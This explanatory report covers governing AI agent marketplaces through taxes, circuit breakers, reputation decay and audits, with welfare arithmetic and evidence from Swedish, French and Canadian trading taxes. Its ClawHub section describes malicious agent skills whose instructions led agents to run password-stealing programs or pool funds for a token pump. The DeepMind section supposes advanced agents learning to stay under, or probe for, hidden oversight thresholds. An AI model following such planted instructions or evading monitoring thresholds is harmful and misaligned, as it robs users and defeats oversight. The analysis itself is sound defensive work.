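# Transaction taxes, circuit breakers, reputation decay and random audits in AI agent marketplaces

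## Agent marketplaces, their typical harms and the four levers

An agent marketplace is a platform on which AI agents offer, buy or exchange goods and services with little human involvement in each trade. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) defines an AI agent as software that acts in other systems for a user and does more than generate text. The user may be a person who wants a hotel room or a firm that wants ten thousand invoices checked. Firms are also starting to use agents as sellers. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents deal with each other at a speed and scale that people cannot supervise.

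The operator of such a platform therefore cannot review each trade, but it can set rules that apply to every trade or every trader. A lever is a rule of this kind that the operator can adjust to change what agents do or which agents may trade. Four levers have long histories in human markets: transaction taxes, circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, the decay of old reputation, and random audits.

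### Marketplaces in operation

NEAR AI runs Agent Market, which works much like a freelance job board. Someone posts a task with a budget, agents reply with a price and a timeline, and the requester picks a bid. The requester's money is held in escrow until the agent has delivered and the requester has accepted the work. NEAR AI's instructions for agents also cover disputes. The market's front page lists goods including code review, translation, datasets, spare computing credits and courier pickups. Requesters pay in the NEAR cryptocurrency or in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar.

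The Mech Marketplace, which Olas (2025) opened in February 2025, offers narrower services such as predictions, data and images. According to Olas, a selling agent watches a blockchain for requests, does the work off the chain and posts the result back to it. The chain then records that a result was delivered, but not whether it was any good.

A third, the Agent Commerce Protocol, comes from Virtuals. Virtuals Protocol's instruction file for agents, *virtuals-protocol-acp*, presents it as a place to hire other agents for any job, digital or physical, and instructs agents to look for a specialist there before trying a job themselves. According to Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer*, each deal has four phases: request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation. In July 2026 an integration let robots hire agents through the protocol within a spending allowance.

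It is hard to say how much real trade happens in these marketplaces. When Olas launched its marketplace, it claimed over 4 million agent transactions, more than 2 million of them between agents, but these are the company's own counts and cover its whole network. One agent that Olas presents as a success, a prediction service on X, had filled 57 paid requests. Forkast leaves open whether a machine buying from another machine is commerce or a sophisticated imitation of it. So there is not yet a long trading record to show how the levers work on agents, and most of the evidence has to come from human markets and simulations.

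### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The best-documented case of bad goods comes from ClawHub, a related kind of public marketplace where anyone could publish add-ons, or "skills", for the AI agent OpenClaw. People run OpenClaw on their own computers, where it can execute commands, open files and use the network. A skill is a small folder built around a text file of instructions, which the agent reads and follows.

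In VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), which came out on 2 February, the malware-scanning service reported hundreds of malicious skills among the roughly 3,000 it had analysed. A single publisher accounted for 314 of them. The fullest count is in Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi, a security firm, found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%, and traced 335 to what looked like one campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's tally had reached 824. On those figures the malicious share fell to a bit under 8% while the number more than doubled. (The 8% is rough, since the tally adds up everything Koi had found and some of it may have been gone by then.)

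The malicious skills posed as harmless tools, such as a YouTube summariser or a crypto wallet tracker, and came with professional-looking documentation and a list of "prerequisites". One prerequisite was to download and run a program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal analysed one such skill, "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package held almost no code and the harm came from following its instructions.

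ClawHub is a borderline agent marketplace, because it distributes parts for agents, while NEAR's market sells work done by agents, and because a human often pasted the harmful command. But its operator faced the same problems as any other marketplace operator: it did not know the sellers, nobody could see the quality of the goods, and the market grew too quickly for manual review.

OpenClaw responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, which now scans every new skill and rescans all active ones daily. Skills judged benign are approved automatically, suspicious ones get a warning label, and malicious ones are blocked from download. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, then examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. One had evaded the scanners by including 22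 megabytes of filler, since many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number next to 824, so screening probably helped a good deal, though Unit 42 did not estimate how many other malicious skills remained. Screening cannot change the incentives of a seller who has found a way past it.

### Four kinds of harm

External harm is damage that a trade does to people outside it. One of the five skills that Unit 42 found, *letssendit*, had agents pool their owners' money in the publisher's wallet before a new crypto token launched. The publisher would buy first, at the lowest price, and the crowd of agents would then look like genuine demand when the token went on public sale. The likely losers were outside buyers who had never heard of the skill. Neither the publisher nor the participating agents had any reason to consider that loss,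 and a marketplace that checked only whether its own users were satisfied could have missed it.

Hidden low quality harms the buyer directly and the market more slowly. The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 using used cars, where only the seller knows which car is a "lemon". Suppose a careful agent's research report is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to produce, mostly in computing, while a careless agent's report is worth $20 and costs $10. Buyers cannot tell the two apart before they pay. If a share *p* of the sellers is careful, a report is worth 20 + 80*p* dollars on average, and that is the most a sensible buyer will offer.

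If half the sellers are careful, buyers offer at most $60. Careful agents lose at least $10 on each sale at that price, so they leave. Only careless agents remain, the price drops to $20 or less, and the $30 gain from each careful report is lost, even though both sides would have wanted the trade. This is adverse selection, in which a market attracts or keeps the worse traders because nobody can see quality. With these numbers, careful agents stay only if they make up at least 62.5% of sellers, because below that share the offer can't reach their $70 cost.

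An agent's safety can be hidden from buyers. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind warn that rigorous safety checks make an agent slower and costlier to run, so agents that skip them can undercut the rest. They propose a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for, but concede that the risk of a complex task is often hard to estimate in advance, which is a problem for certification.

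Cheating after a deal is struck is a different problem, because the agent may be capable of good work. For example, an agent takes a job to check 500 invoices, checks 50, and hands in a confident summary of all of them. Escrow protects the buyer only as far as the buyer can judge the delivery. On NEAR's market, each submission is supposed to include a "hash proof". A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which can show that the file has not changed since the hash was made, but not whether the agent checked the other 450 invoices. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a draft technical specification, is meant to fill gaps that include the lack of any standard way for a hired agent to prove that it did the work.

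*Money-radar*, another of the five skills in Unit 42's report, comes close to this pattern. It posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. Each time it was used, it fetched a list of about 60 products with referral links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could replace the list at any time after installation, so an inspection on the day of the deal would not have shown what the skill would recommend a month later.

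The last kind is the fast cascade, in which each agent's reaction becomes the next agent's input. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) follows the common explanation that automated trading programs set it off. In an agent marketplace, a cascade might start with one wrong price for computing time. Buying agents rush in, others read the rush as a shortage and raise their bids, and thousands of trades go through before a person has opened the alert. Such a cascade is hard to handle with any rule that works by finding the guilty party, because no agent has cheated or sold bad goods.

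### What each lever acts on

A transaction tax raises the price of trading by charging every trade, regardless of its quality. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax is a more targeted version in which the charge equals the harm the trade does to outsiders.

A circuit breaker restricts access to the market by automatically stopping trade when some measure crosses a limit. It may stop everyone (a market-wide halt) or suspend one agent (an agent freeze).

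Under reputation decay, the operator keeps only part of an agent's old score in each period, so early successes and failures count for less over time.

Random audits raise the chance that a violation is caught. The operator checks randomly chosen trades or agents and penalises any violation it finds, for instance by taking the agent's stake, a deposit made beforehand.

A lever aimed at one harm can affect others. Suppose the sellers of research reports in the earlier example must pay a flat charge of $5 per sale. A careful agent then needs $75 to break even, and the minimum share of careful sellers needed to keep them in the market rises from 62.5% to almost 69%. A charge meant to reduce junk trades could therefore push a fragile market into adverse selection. Whether the charge is worthwhile depends on welfare, which is all gains from trade minus external harm and the cost of running the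 rules. These spillovers are also the reason to study the levers together, as in the SWARM simulation.

### The two DeepMind papers

The two papers already mentioned, which share most of their authors, give the fullest account of governing AI agents through market rules. *Virtual Agent Economies*, from September 2025, is largely about boundaries. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents transact. They sort these economies by whether someone designed them or they grew unplanned, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much they and the human economy affect each other. They think the present course leads to a vast, unplanned and highly permeable economy, so a crash inside it could spread to the human economy.

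For reputation, they suggest signed digital credentials. A marketplace certifies that a seller has completed its past deals, and the seller keeps the certificate for later buyers to verify. For oversight, they propose three tiers. AI overseers watch the market in real time and flag anomalies, automated adjudicators can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts review only the hardest cases.

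*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) starts from a more speculative premise. Tomašev and colleagues argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of many less capable agents that trade skills with one another, in which case safety work on single models would miss it. Their market rules can be useful even to readers who doubt this premise, and they recommend the rules for ordinary agents as well.

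The paper proposes a version of both taxes. The corrective one is a fee for writing to a shared database. An agent that dumps near-duplicate text there makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else, so the fee would rise with how closely the new text matches what the database already holds. It would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for one that is novel and verifiable. The paper adds that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and that each application would need its own way to estimate what information is worth. It also suggests tiny taxes on every interaction between agents to deter spam and brute-force haggling, but cautions that these carry their own risks.

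Their circuit breakers escalate in steps. A jump in the frequency of transactions, or one group's attempt to grab resources, might first trigger higher fees or a speed limit for the agents involved. All non-essential activity would pause only in extreme cases. Full trading would resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

The other two levers, reputation decay and random audits, appear only in related forms. Tomašev and colleagues call for reputation systems that resist manipulation and for stakes that an agent forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds its conduct malicious or negligent, but their section on reputation sets no rate at which old conduct should fade. They expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they propose keeping the conditions that trigger an intervention secret and changing them, as in financial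 audits, rather than choosing targets at random. An agent that trades often enough may still work out a hidden threshold by trial and error, whereas knowing the odds of a random audit would not help it avoid one.

These measures are still proposals. Neither paper reports an experiment or a simulation of its rules, and the December paper acknowledges that many of the measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. The September paper recommends pilots on bounded tasks, such as running a campus energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles. The case for combining many measures also assumes that they fail for largely unrelated reasons, which only trials could check. There is some reason to doubt this, because a reputation score, a freeze and a forfeited stake all become much less effective if an agent can return under a new name. The December paper would therefore require every agent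 to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. A registry of these identities needs a central authority, and Tomašev and colleagues count the capture of that authority, by powerful people or by the agents themselves, among the serious risks of their scheme.

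## Counting harm and welfare

Every rule has drawbacks, so an operator needs a way to tell whether a rule does more good than harm. The usual measure is welfare, which is the gains from trade minus external harm and running costs. Governments take a similar approach. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, bases its idea of social value on welfare economics.

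The gain from a trade is the most the buyer would have paid, minus what the work cost the seller. For the careful research report in the earlier example, that is $100 − $70 = $30. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split this gain. At $80 the seller gets $10 and the buyer $20, while at $95 the seller gets $25 and the buyer $5.

### Payments and real losses

Payments that a rule creates cancel out in the same way. If the operator charges $5 on the report, the buyer and seller have $5 less between them and the operator has $5 more. Welfare stays the same as long as the trade still happens.

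In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) likewise puts the social cost of a fine at about zero, apart from the cost of collecting it, because somebody receives what the offender pays. Prison has a higher social cost because the prisoner loses earnings and freedom while everyone else pays for guards and buildings. Becker writes the social cost of a punishment as *b* times its cost to the offender, with *b* near 0 for fines and above 1 for prison.

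On that scale, a forfeited stake is close to a fine if the victim or the operator gets the money. Freezing an honest agent by mistake is closer to prison, because the agent loses its earnings, its customers lose a supplier, and nobody receives a payment. Rivals may pick up some of the work, however.

Audit labour is a real loss because reviewers could have spent the time on other work. Stealing a crypto wallet transfers wealth from the victim to the thief, but Becker argues that theft also wastes resources, because thieves use up time and equipment and take risks. If anyone can become a thief, people will keep entering the trade until those costs roughly equal the loot, so the victims' losses are a fair first estimate of the resources wasted. The estimate is less accurate for a thief with few rivals, who may keep much of the loot as profit.

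Potential victims also spend money on protection. Becker's figures for the United States in 1965 include about $2 billion of private spending on alarms, guards and similar precautions, and more than $4 billion of public spending on police, courts and corrections. He thought both figures were too low.

### Deadweight loss

A charge does harm when it stops a worthwhile trade. The research report has a gain of $30, so it still goes ahead under a $5 charge. A small job with a gain of $3 does not, and since the operator collects no charge either, the $3 is lost to everyone. Deadweight loss is the total gain from the worthwhile trades that a rule prevents.

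This loss grows roughly with the square of the charge. Econlib's *Deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax* has a short proof for the simplest case, in which sellers will supply any amount at a fixed price *P*. A charge *t* then raises the price by *t*, and sales fall from *Q* by

Δ*Q* = *n* × (*t*/*P*) × *Q*,

where *n* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. The buyers who leave first barely wanted to buy, and the last to leave valued the purchase at almost *t* more than the old price. The average lost trade was therefore worth about *t*/2, which gives

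deadweight loss = ½ × *t* × Δ*Q* = ½ × *n* × *Q* × *t*²/*P*.

The charge enters twice, because a higher charge stops more trades and the additional trades it stops are more valuable ones.

Suppose agents sell 1,000 translations a day at $20 each, with a demand elasticity of 1. A $1 charge raises the price by 5% and stops 50 sales, for a welfare loss of $25. A $2 charge stops 100 sales, for a loss of $100. Doubling the charge therefore quadruples the loss, while revenue from the charge slightly less than doubles, from $950 to $1,800.

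The square rule is an approximation. It assumes that buyers respond steadily as the price rises, and it fails once the charge is high enough to stop all trade. It also assumes that every lost trade would have been a good one, which is doubtful in a market with cheats.

### An example market

A small invented market can show how these quantities fit together. Honest agents make 100 trades, with private gains (those of the buyer and seller together) spread evenly from $0 to $10. The average is $5, so honest trade is worth $500. Cheats make another 20 trades, with private gains spread evenly from $5 to $10. These average $7.50 and add up to $150, but each harmful trade costs outsiders $12, or $240 in all. Welfare is

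500 + 150 − 240 = 410.

Each harmful trade lowers welfare, since even the most profitable one gains $10 and costs outsiders $12. Preventing all 20, and no other trades, would raise welfare by $90, to $500, so no rule can be worth more than $90. A real rule raises welfare only if its running costs and the value of the honest trades it prevents total less than that. An audit programme that used $100 of labour would lower welfare even if it caught every cheat.

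One important assumption is that buyers get what they pay for, so all the harm falls on outsiders and there is no adverse selection. Another is that harmful trades are more profitable on average than honest ones. This is plausible when outsiders bear the harm, but it makes a flat charge less effective, because a flat charge drives out the least profitable trades first.

### Harm rate and total harm

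In the example market, one trade in six is harmful, and the average trade costs outsiders $2. If the operator closes the market every other day, half of the honest trades and half of the harmful ones stop. One trade in six is still harmful, but only ten harmful trades remain, and total harm falls from $240 to $120. Reporting only the rate would hide this benefit to outsiders. Welfare also halves, to $205, because the closure destroys $250 of honest gains.

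The rate can also rise without any extra harm. If 40 honest agents with one trade each move to a rival platform, one trade in four is now harmful, but outsiders still lose $240. On ClawHub, by contrast, the malicious share of skills fell while the number of malicious skills Koi had found kept rising.

This distinction affects how to read the SWARM simulation, which applies all four levers to simulated agents. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports a measure called toxicity. The software estimates the probability *p* that each interaction is beneficial, and toxicity is the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted interactions. A toxicity of 0.30 means that the average accepted interaction has an estimated 30% chance of being harmful. Because toxicity is a rate, total harm can fall a lot while toxicity stays the same, if fewer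 interactions take place. The paper's welfare figures also need careful reading, because they are based on payoffs that subtract taxes and omit harm that the agents do not bear.

### Whether a cheat's gains count

The figure of 410 includes the $150 of private gains from harmful trades. Becker would include these gains because he defines the net damage from an offence as the harm to others minus the gain to the offender. He treats crime like any other activity that harms outsiders. On this view some offences are worth tolerating, and he asks how many offences society should permit.

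George Stigler, another Chicago economist, objected two years later in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970). He asks what evidence there is that society places any positive value on what a murderer, a rapist or an arsonist gains from the crime. He grants that a few crimes may bring some social gain, giving the example of an arsonist who warms the neighbouring houses.

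Without the $150, welfare in the example market starts at $500 − $240 = $260, and a perfect rule is worth up to $240. Whether the $150 is counted can reverse a decision. A rule that stops every cheat but costs $100 in audit labour and lost honest trades leaves welfare at $400, which is slightly worse than the starting point of $410 with the $150 included, but far better than $260 without it.

If each trade causes $12 of harm, all 20 harmful trades should stop under both Becker's and Stigler's methods, provided stopping them is free. If the harm is $8, the results differ because eight of the 20 trades have private gains above $8. Those eight count as improvements under Becker's method, while all 20 still count as losses under Stigler's.

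Stigler thought that Becker had counted offenders' gains partly to explain why penalties should not rise without limit. He offered another explanation, marginal deterrence. If a thief will lose a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. An operator that confiscates an agent's whole stake for a late delivery creates the same problem, because the agent then risks no further penalty by faking the work. So an operator can refuse to count offenders' gains and still have a good reason to keep penalties in proportion.

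Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, traces the argument through several later writers. Lewin and Trumbull sided with Stigler in 1990, arguing that calling an act criminal already means judging that it has no social value. Friedman replied in 2000 that this assumes the conclusion, because if benefits to bad people count for nothing, any rule against bad people is automatically efficient, and economics can no longer help decide what the rules should be. Miceli leans towards counting offenders' gains. He uses Ronald Coase's example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops, where it is unclear who is harming whom until the law has said whether the rancher or the farmer has the right to use the land.

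Friedman's objection is strong in a marketplace because the operator writes the rules. An operator could forbid agents to deal with repeat customers off the platform, call such deals cheating, and then count no loss when those deals stop. But it would be odd to count the value of stolen passwords as a benefit to the publisher of the malicious skill that stole them.

Miceli cites a result that removes part of the disagreement. Curry and Doyle showed in 2016 that if offenders could have obtained the same benefit legally, maximising welfare is equivalent to minimising the costs of crime, whether or not the offenders' gains are counted. An agent that steals computing time could have bought it, so the result plausibly covers that case. It doesn't cover *letssendit*, the token scheme that Unit 42 found on ClawHub, because its publisher had no honest way to make that profit.

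A welfare measure can also count part of the gains from harmful trades. *Crime and Punishment* (McDonald, 1987) generalises the model by giving victims and offenders separate weights. If the gains from harmful trades get a weight *w* between 0 and 1, welfare in the example market starts at 260 + 150*w*, and a perfect rule adds 240 − 150*w*. With a weight of one half, these amounts are 335 and 165.

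Some such discount can be argued for even on Stigler's view, because the $150 includes whatever the cheats' customers gained, and some of those customers may not have known that outsiders would pay. The $100 rule above passes at any weight below about 0.93, so only someone very close to Becker's position would reject it. The weight will matter more for other rules, and an operator should check the result at both 410 and 260 before claiming a rule pays for itself.

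### Who bears the costs

Welfare counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, so two rules can produce equal welfare but affect people very differently. Suppose two rules each stop all 20 harmful trades. The first uses $50 of audit labour. The second turns away ten honest newcomers whose trades would have produced gains of $5 each. Welfare is 450 either way. The operator pays for the audits and will probably recover the money through fees, which spreads the cost across many users. Under the second rule, the ten newcomers and their would-be buyers bear the whole cost, and the newcomers also lose the chance to build a record that might have let them in later.

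Honest sellers bear costs that an operator can easily overlook. An agent that passes an audit may still have spent an hour of computing and some of its owner's time collecting evidence, while the operator records only the auditor's hour. Stigler similarly complained that enforcement agencies did not fully account for the costs they imposed on the people they regulated. He argued that a justice system should in principle count the defence expenses of people it acquits among its own costs. Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because honesty then offers less protection from punishment.

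A charge often falls on someone other than the party that pays it. In the translation example, sellers supply any amount at a fixed price, so buyers bear the entire charge even if the operator collects it from sellers. Stigler observed that regulated firms pass the costs of regulation on to their customers and to the owners of specialised resources in the industry. He called this perverse where the regulation was meant to help poorer consumers.

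The operator's interests can differ a good deal from welfare. The $2 charge on translations destroys $100 of welfare a day but brings the operator $1,800. Harm to outsiders doesn't appear in its accounts unless they sue, complain publicly or persuade a regulator to act. An operator that considers only its profit will therefore tend to charge too much and spend too little on protecting outsiders.

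Counts of enforcement activity don't measure its effect on welfare. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants to check the labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. Those figures show how busy the agency was, but not how much mislabelling it prevented or what the inspections cost the plants. A tally of frozen agents or completed audits likewise omits the harm prevented and the costs imposed on marketplace participants.

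## Transaction taxes

Transaction taxes are the easiest of the four mechanisms to run, because the operator only needs to know that a trade happened. It can add a fixed amount to each payment and let the agents decide which trades are still worth making. However, the agents may give up harmless trades and keep making harmful ones.

### Charges with different purposes

A flat charge is the same for every trade, so a $3 charge applies to both a $5 translation and a $500 code review. A commission is a percentage of the price that the operator keeps as payment for running the marketplace. A 10% commission takes 50 cents from the translation and $50 from the code review, so it burdens small jobs much less than the flat charge does. It raises nothing from free listings or unsolicited messages, however much harm they cause. A corrective tax is based on the amount of harm, regardless of price.

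Governments may one day add their own charge. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. (Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and many providers bill by the token.) At a 10% rate, the government would receive ten cents for every dollar the provider bills. Irwin and colleagues want to protect public revenue in case AI takes over work that now yields wage taxes. They would tax only final consumption and exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another, so much of the trade between firms' agents would presumably be untaxed.

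A token tax is not meant to reduce harmful dealing, and it could worsen the problem of hidden low quality because careful work uses more computing. In the earlier research report example, the careful agent spends $70 on a report and the careless one spends $10. If they spent all of that on tokens, a 10% tax would add $7 and $1 respectively. Careful agents would then have to make up about 71% of sellers to stay in the market, up from 62.5%.

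### The argument for a corrective tax

The usual argument for corrective taxes, which economists associate with Arthur Pigou, has five steps:

1. Traders go ahead with a trade when their joint gain is larger than any charge on it.
2. Some trades harm outsiders, and the traders ignore that harm.
3. Without a charge, therefore, some trades go ahead even though they cost outsiders more than they bring the traders.
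4. The operator charges each trade an amount equal to its harm to outsiders.
5. Traders now go ahead only if their gain exceeds the harm, so the charge stops the trades that lower welfare and no others.

The charge works by changing which trades happen, so the argument doesn't require the operator to give the money to the victims, although the operator may do so.

A flat charge fails at step 4 because it takes the same amount from an honest translation as from a scam, so traders have no reason to prefer harmless deals. Step 1 can also fail. An agent whose owner never told it to consider fees may keep trading at a loss, and an agent spending stolen money has little reason to care what a trade costs.

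### A flat charge in the example market

In the example market, the smallest gain among the 100 honest trades is zero, and among the 20 harmful trades it is $5. A $3 charge therefore stops 30 honest trades and no harmful ones. The lost trades had an average gain of $1.50, so welfare falls by $45, and outsiders are no better off.

A $6 charge stops four of the harmful trades. Each would have gained the traders about $5.50 and cost outsiders $12, so stopping them raises welfare by $26. But the charge also stops 60 honest trades with an average gain of $3, for a loss of $180.

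| Charge | Honest trades left | Harmful trades left | Harmful share | Harm to outsiders | Operator's revenue | Welfare | Welfare without cheats' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 16.7% | $240 | $0 | $410 | $260 |
| $3 on every trade | 70 | 20 | 22.2% | $240 | $270 | $365 | $215 |
| $6 on every trade | 40 | 16 | 28.6% | $192 | $336 | $256 | $128 |
| $12 on harmful trades only | 100 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

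Revenue increases as welfare falls. The corrective charge in the last row raises no money because no cheat gains enough to pay it.

Every increase in the flat charge from zero lowers welfare, whether or not welfare includes the cheats' gains. Charging $2, the average harm per trade, would stop 20 honest trades and lower welfare to $390. The average harm is the wrong guide because a charge only affects whether marginal trades happen, and in this market the trades that barely cover a $2 charge are all honest.

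The result would be different if the cheats made only pennies per trade.

### Postage and spam

Spam fits that description. Suppose honest agents in a marketplace send 1,000 unsolicited offers a day, with joint gains spread evenly from $0 to $2. A spammer sends 100,000 messages a day and earns a tenth of a cent from each. Each message costs the receiving agent one cent in computing, because the agent has to read it before discarding it. The spammer therefore earns $100 a day and costs its recipients $1,000.

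A charge of 0.2 cents per message makes this spam unprofitable and raises welfare by $900 a day. It also stops about one honest offer, worth a tenth of a cent, and the remaining honest senders pay the operator about $2 in total. The charge works like postage, and its effect here is a good reason to take seriously Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion of tiny taxes on every interaction.

Postage can also be a small puzzle that the sender's machine has to solve before the message goes out, which avoids the need for a payment system. But then the honest senders' $2 is a real loss, because the electricity benefits nobody. A spammer who has hijacked other people's machines also pays nothing for the puzzles. Charging money has a similar weakness, since a spammer may spend from stolen wallets like those that the malicious skills on ClawHub collected.

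Postage becomes less useful as the abuse becomes more profitable. A fraud that takes $50 from one recipient in 10,000 earns half a cent per message, so a charge of 0.6 cents would stop it, along with about three honest offers a day. If better targeting raises the success rate to one in 100, each message earns 50 cents, and a charge high enough to stop the fraud would also stop a quarter of the honest offers. Language models make it cheap to write a separate message for each target, so well-targeted fraud may be more common in a marketplace of AI agents.

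### Sweden's tax on share trading

Supporters of taxes on financial trading make a claim much like the one about spam. They think short-term speculators gain the least from each trade and make prices swing for no good reason, so a small tax would drive them out while barely affecting an investor who holds shares for years. Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* sets out this view and the reply that short-term traders also provide the offers that everyone else trades against. Without them, a seller may find no buyer until the price has dropped a long way.

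Sweden tried a transaction tax in 1984. A trade between two investors who used a broker was taxed at 1% of its value, and the rate rose to 2% in July 1986. According to Barr and Sellin, the government mainly needed revenue, and trade unions resented the high wages in finance. Calming the market was a minor motive.

Sweden's tax fell on the services of Swedish brokers, so a foreign owner of Swedish shares could avoid it by using a broker in London. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, followed a group of large American institutions that traded in Sweden. In 1987 these institutions paid an average tax of 1.36% for buying and later selling a share, when the legal rate was 2%. By 1990 they were paying 0.26%, although the legal rate was still 2%. Their total trading in Swedish shares hardly changed.

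In 1989, 23% of trading in Ericsson, the most active Swedish stock, took place in Stockholm, with the rest in London and New York. In 1992, after Sweden had abolished the tax, Stockholm's share of Ericsson trading was 41%. Its average share across about a dozen large companies recovered less, from 52% in 1991 to 56% in 1992. Campbell and Froot's figures begin in 1988, four years into the tax, so they don't show how much trading had already moved abroad by then.

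The bond market reacted more strongly to a far smaller tax. From January 1989 the tax on buying and selling a long-term bond was 0.03%, almost seventy times lower than the tax on shares. In its first week, bond trading was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987, and trading in futures on bonds and bills was down about 98%, though much of the fall in futures came before the tax took effect, in anticipation of it. Traders had switched to untaxed contracts with nearly the same payoffs, some of which they could arrange without a broker. The finance ministry had expected 1,500 million kronor a year from this part of the tax and received about 50 million.

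Barr and Sellin found that the tax had no significant effect on price volatility in either direction. In their simplest statistical model, the tax made share prices more volatile and Treasury bill prices less volatile. But that model assumed that extreme days were much rarer than they were, and once they corrected for this, both effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The tax may also have cost existing shareholders money when it was announced. The Swedish share index fell 2.2% that day, according to Campbell and Froot, who cite Umlauf (1993), *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*. The fall makes sense because buyers who expect to pay tax on a later sale should offer less today, but a single day's movement is weak evidence. Sweden abolished the last of these taxes in December 1991.

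### France's tax of 2012

From 1 August 2012, buyers of French shares paid a 0.2% tax, a tenth of Sweden's highest rate. There are better data on who responded to the French tax than to the Swedish one. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, compared the change in a taxed group with the change in an untaxed one over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups.

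The study found that trading fell by about 10% on average. The most active shares, for which the exchange already paid high-speed firms to supply offers, were barely affected. In the other shares, trading fell by 20% and market quality declined significantly.

The most useful result concerns the high-speed firms, which make a very large number of trades at a small gain each and are the share traders most like the spammer. Their trading fell by 35%, even though they were in practice exempt from the tax, because the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had widened and fewer other people were trading. If their trading had been mostly harmful, a drop in it should have improved the market. Colliard and Hoffmann found no support for this and concluded that lower volume had made shares harder to trade and the market worse.

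The tax moved some French shares from frequent traders to longer-term investors. Colliard and Hoffmann think this could improve how companies are run, a benefit that measures of trading quality would miss. The tax raised €198 million from August to December, compared with an initial projection of €1.1 billion a year.

Other studies of the French tax found less harm. The ECB (2013) found no significant lasting effect on volatility or bid-ask spreads, and thought the exemption for market makers was the likely reason. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, found that traders had changed their behaviour before the tax began. After excluding such short-run effects, they found weak evidence of lasting falls in trading and volatility. The 10% figure may therefore partly reflect timing, and the damage was probably modest, at least for the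 most traded shares. These findings give little support to the hope that a flat tax singles out harmful traders.

### Canada's message fees

Canada's fee is the closest of the three to postage because the regulator, IIROC, charged for messages as well as trades. IIROC recovers its costs from the firms it supervises. Until April 2012 it based its fees only on trades. It then began to charge for every order, change and cancellation as well, to cover the computing it needed to monitor them.

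The fee was tiny. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, quote a bank's estimate for April 2012 of $0.00022 per message and about $0.055 per trade, so 250 messages cost as much as one trade. Even so, the number of messages fell by around 30% from March to April. A firm's bill depended on its share of all messages that month, so nobody knew the rate in advance, and Malinova and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty made the reaction stronger. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports that high-speed traders' daily messages fell by about 20%.

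Many of the lost messages had been useful. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference, or spread, between its two prices. It has to send messages updating both prices whenever there is news, or a better-informed trader will take the outdated offer. If updates cost money, the firm sends fewer of them and widens its spread to cover the extra risk. Market makers did this, and spreads across the market rose by 9%.

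It is less clear who paid for this, because versions of the paper differ. In the 2013 draft, institutions paid more when they accepted an existing offer, but small investors did not. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), another version, reports that spreads rose by 13% and small investors paid 9% larger spreads. In both versions, the fee made the market more expensive overall.

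The Canadian fee was based on a real cost, as a corrective charge should be, but it did not account for the benefit that the same messages brought to other traders. An agent marketplace could easily repeat the mistake. If an agent sends a revised quote each time the price of computing changes, its messages use up the marketplace's capacity, but they also let buyers see an accurate price. A corrective charge would have to subtract the benefit to buyers from the cost of the capacity used, and the operator's accounts record only that cost.

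### Trade that leaves or changes shape

Agents can leave a taxed market even more easily than the foreign owners of Swedish shares could. Two agents that have met on a marketplace can make their next deal directly, with a transfer from one wallet to another. Pairs that already trust each other are the most likely to do this, because they least need escrow and reputation scores. A flat charge would therefore tend to move the safest trades off the platform and leave the deals between strangers.

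If the tax moves a deal with a gain of $2 to another platform instead of preventing it, the $2 is not lost, so the $45 loss in the example market would shrink. But harmful deals can move too, and any harm they do to outsiders continues where the operator can no longer see it. An operator that measures only its own platform could mistake the departure of these deals for a reduction in harm.

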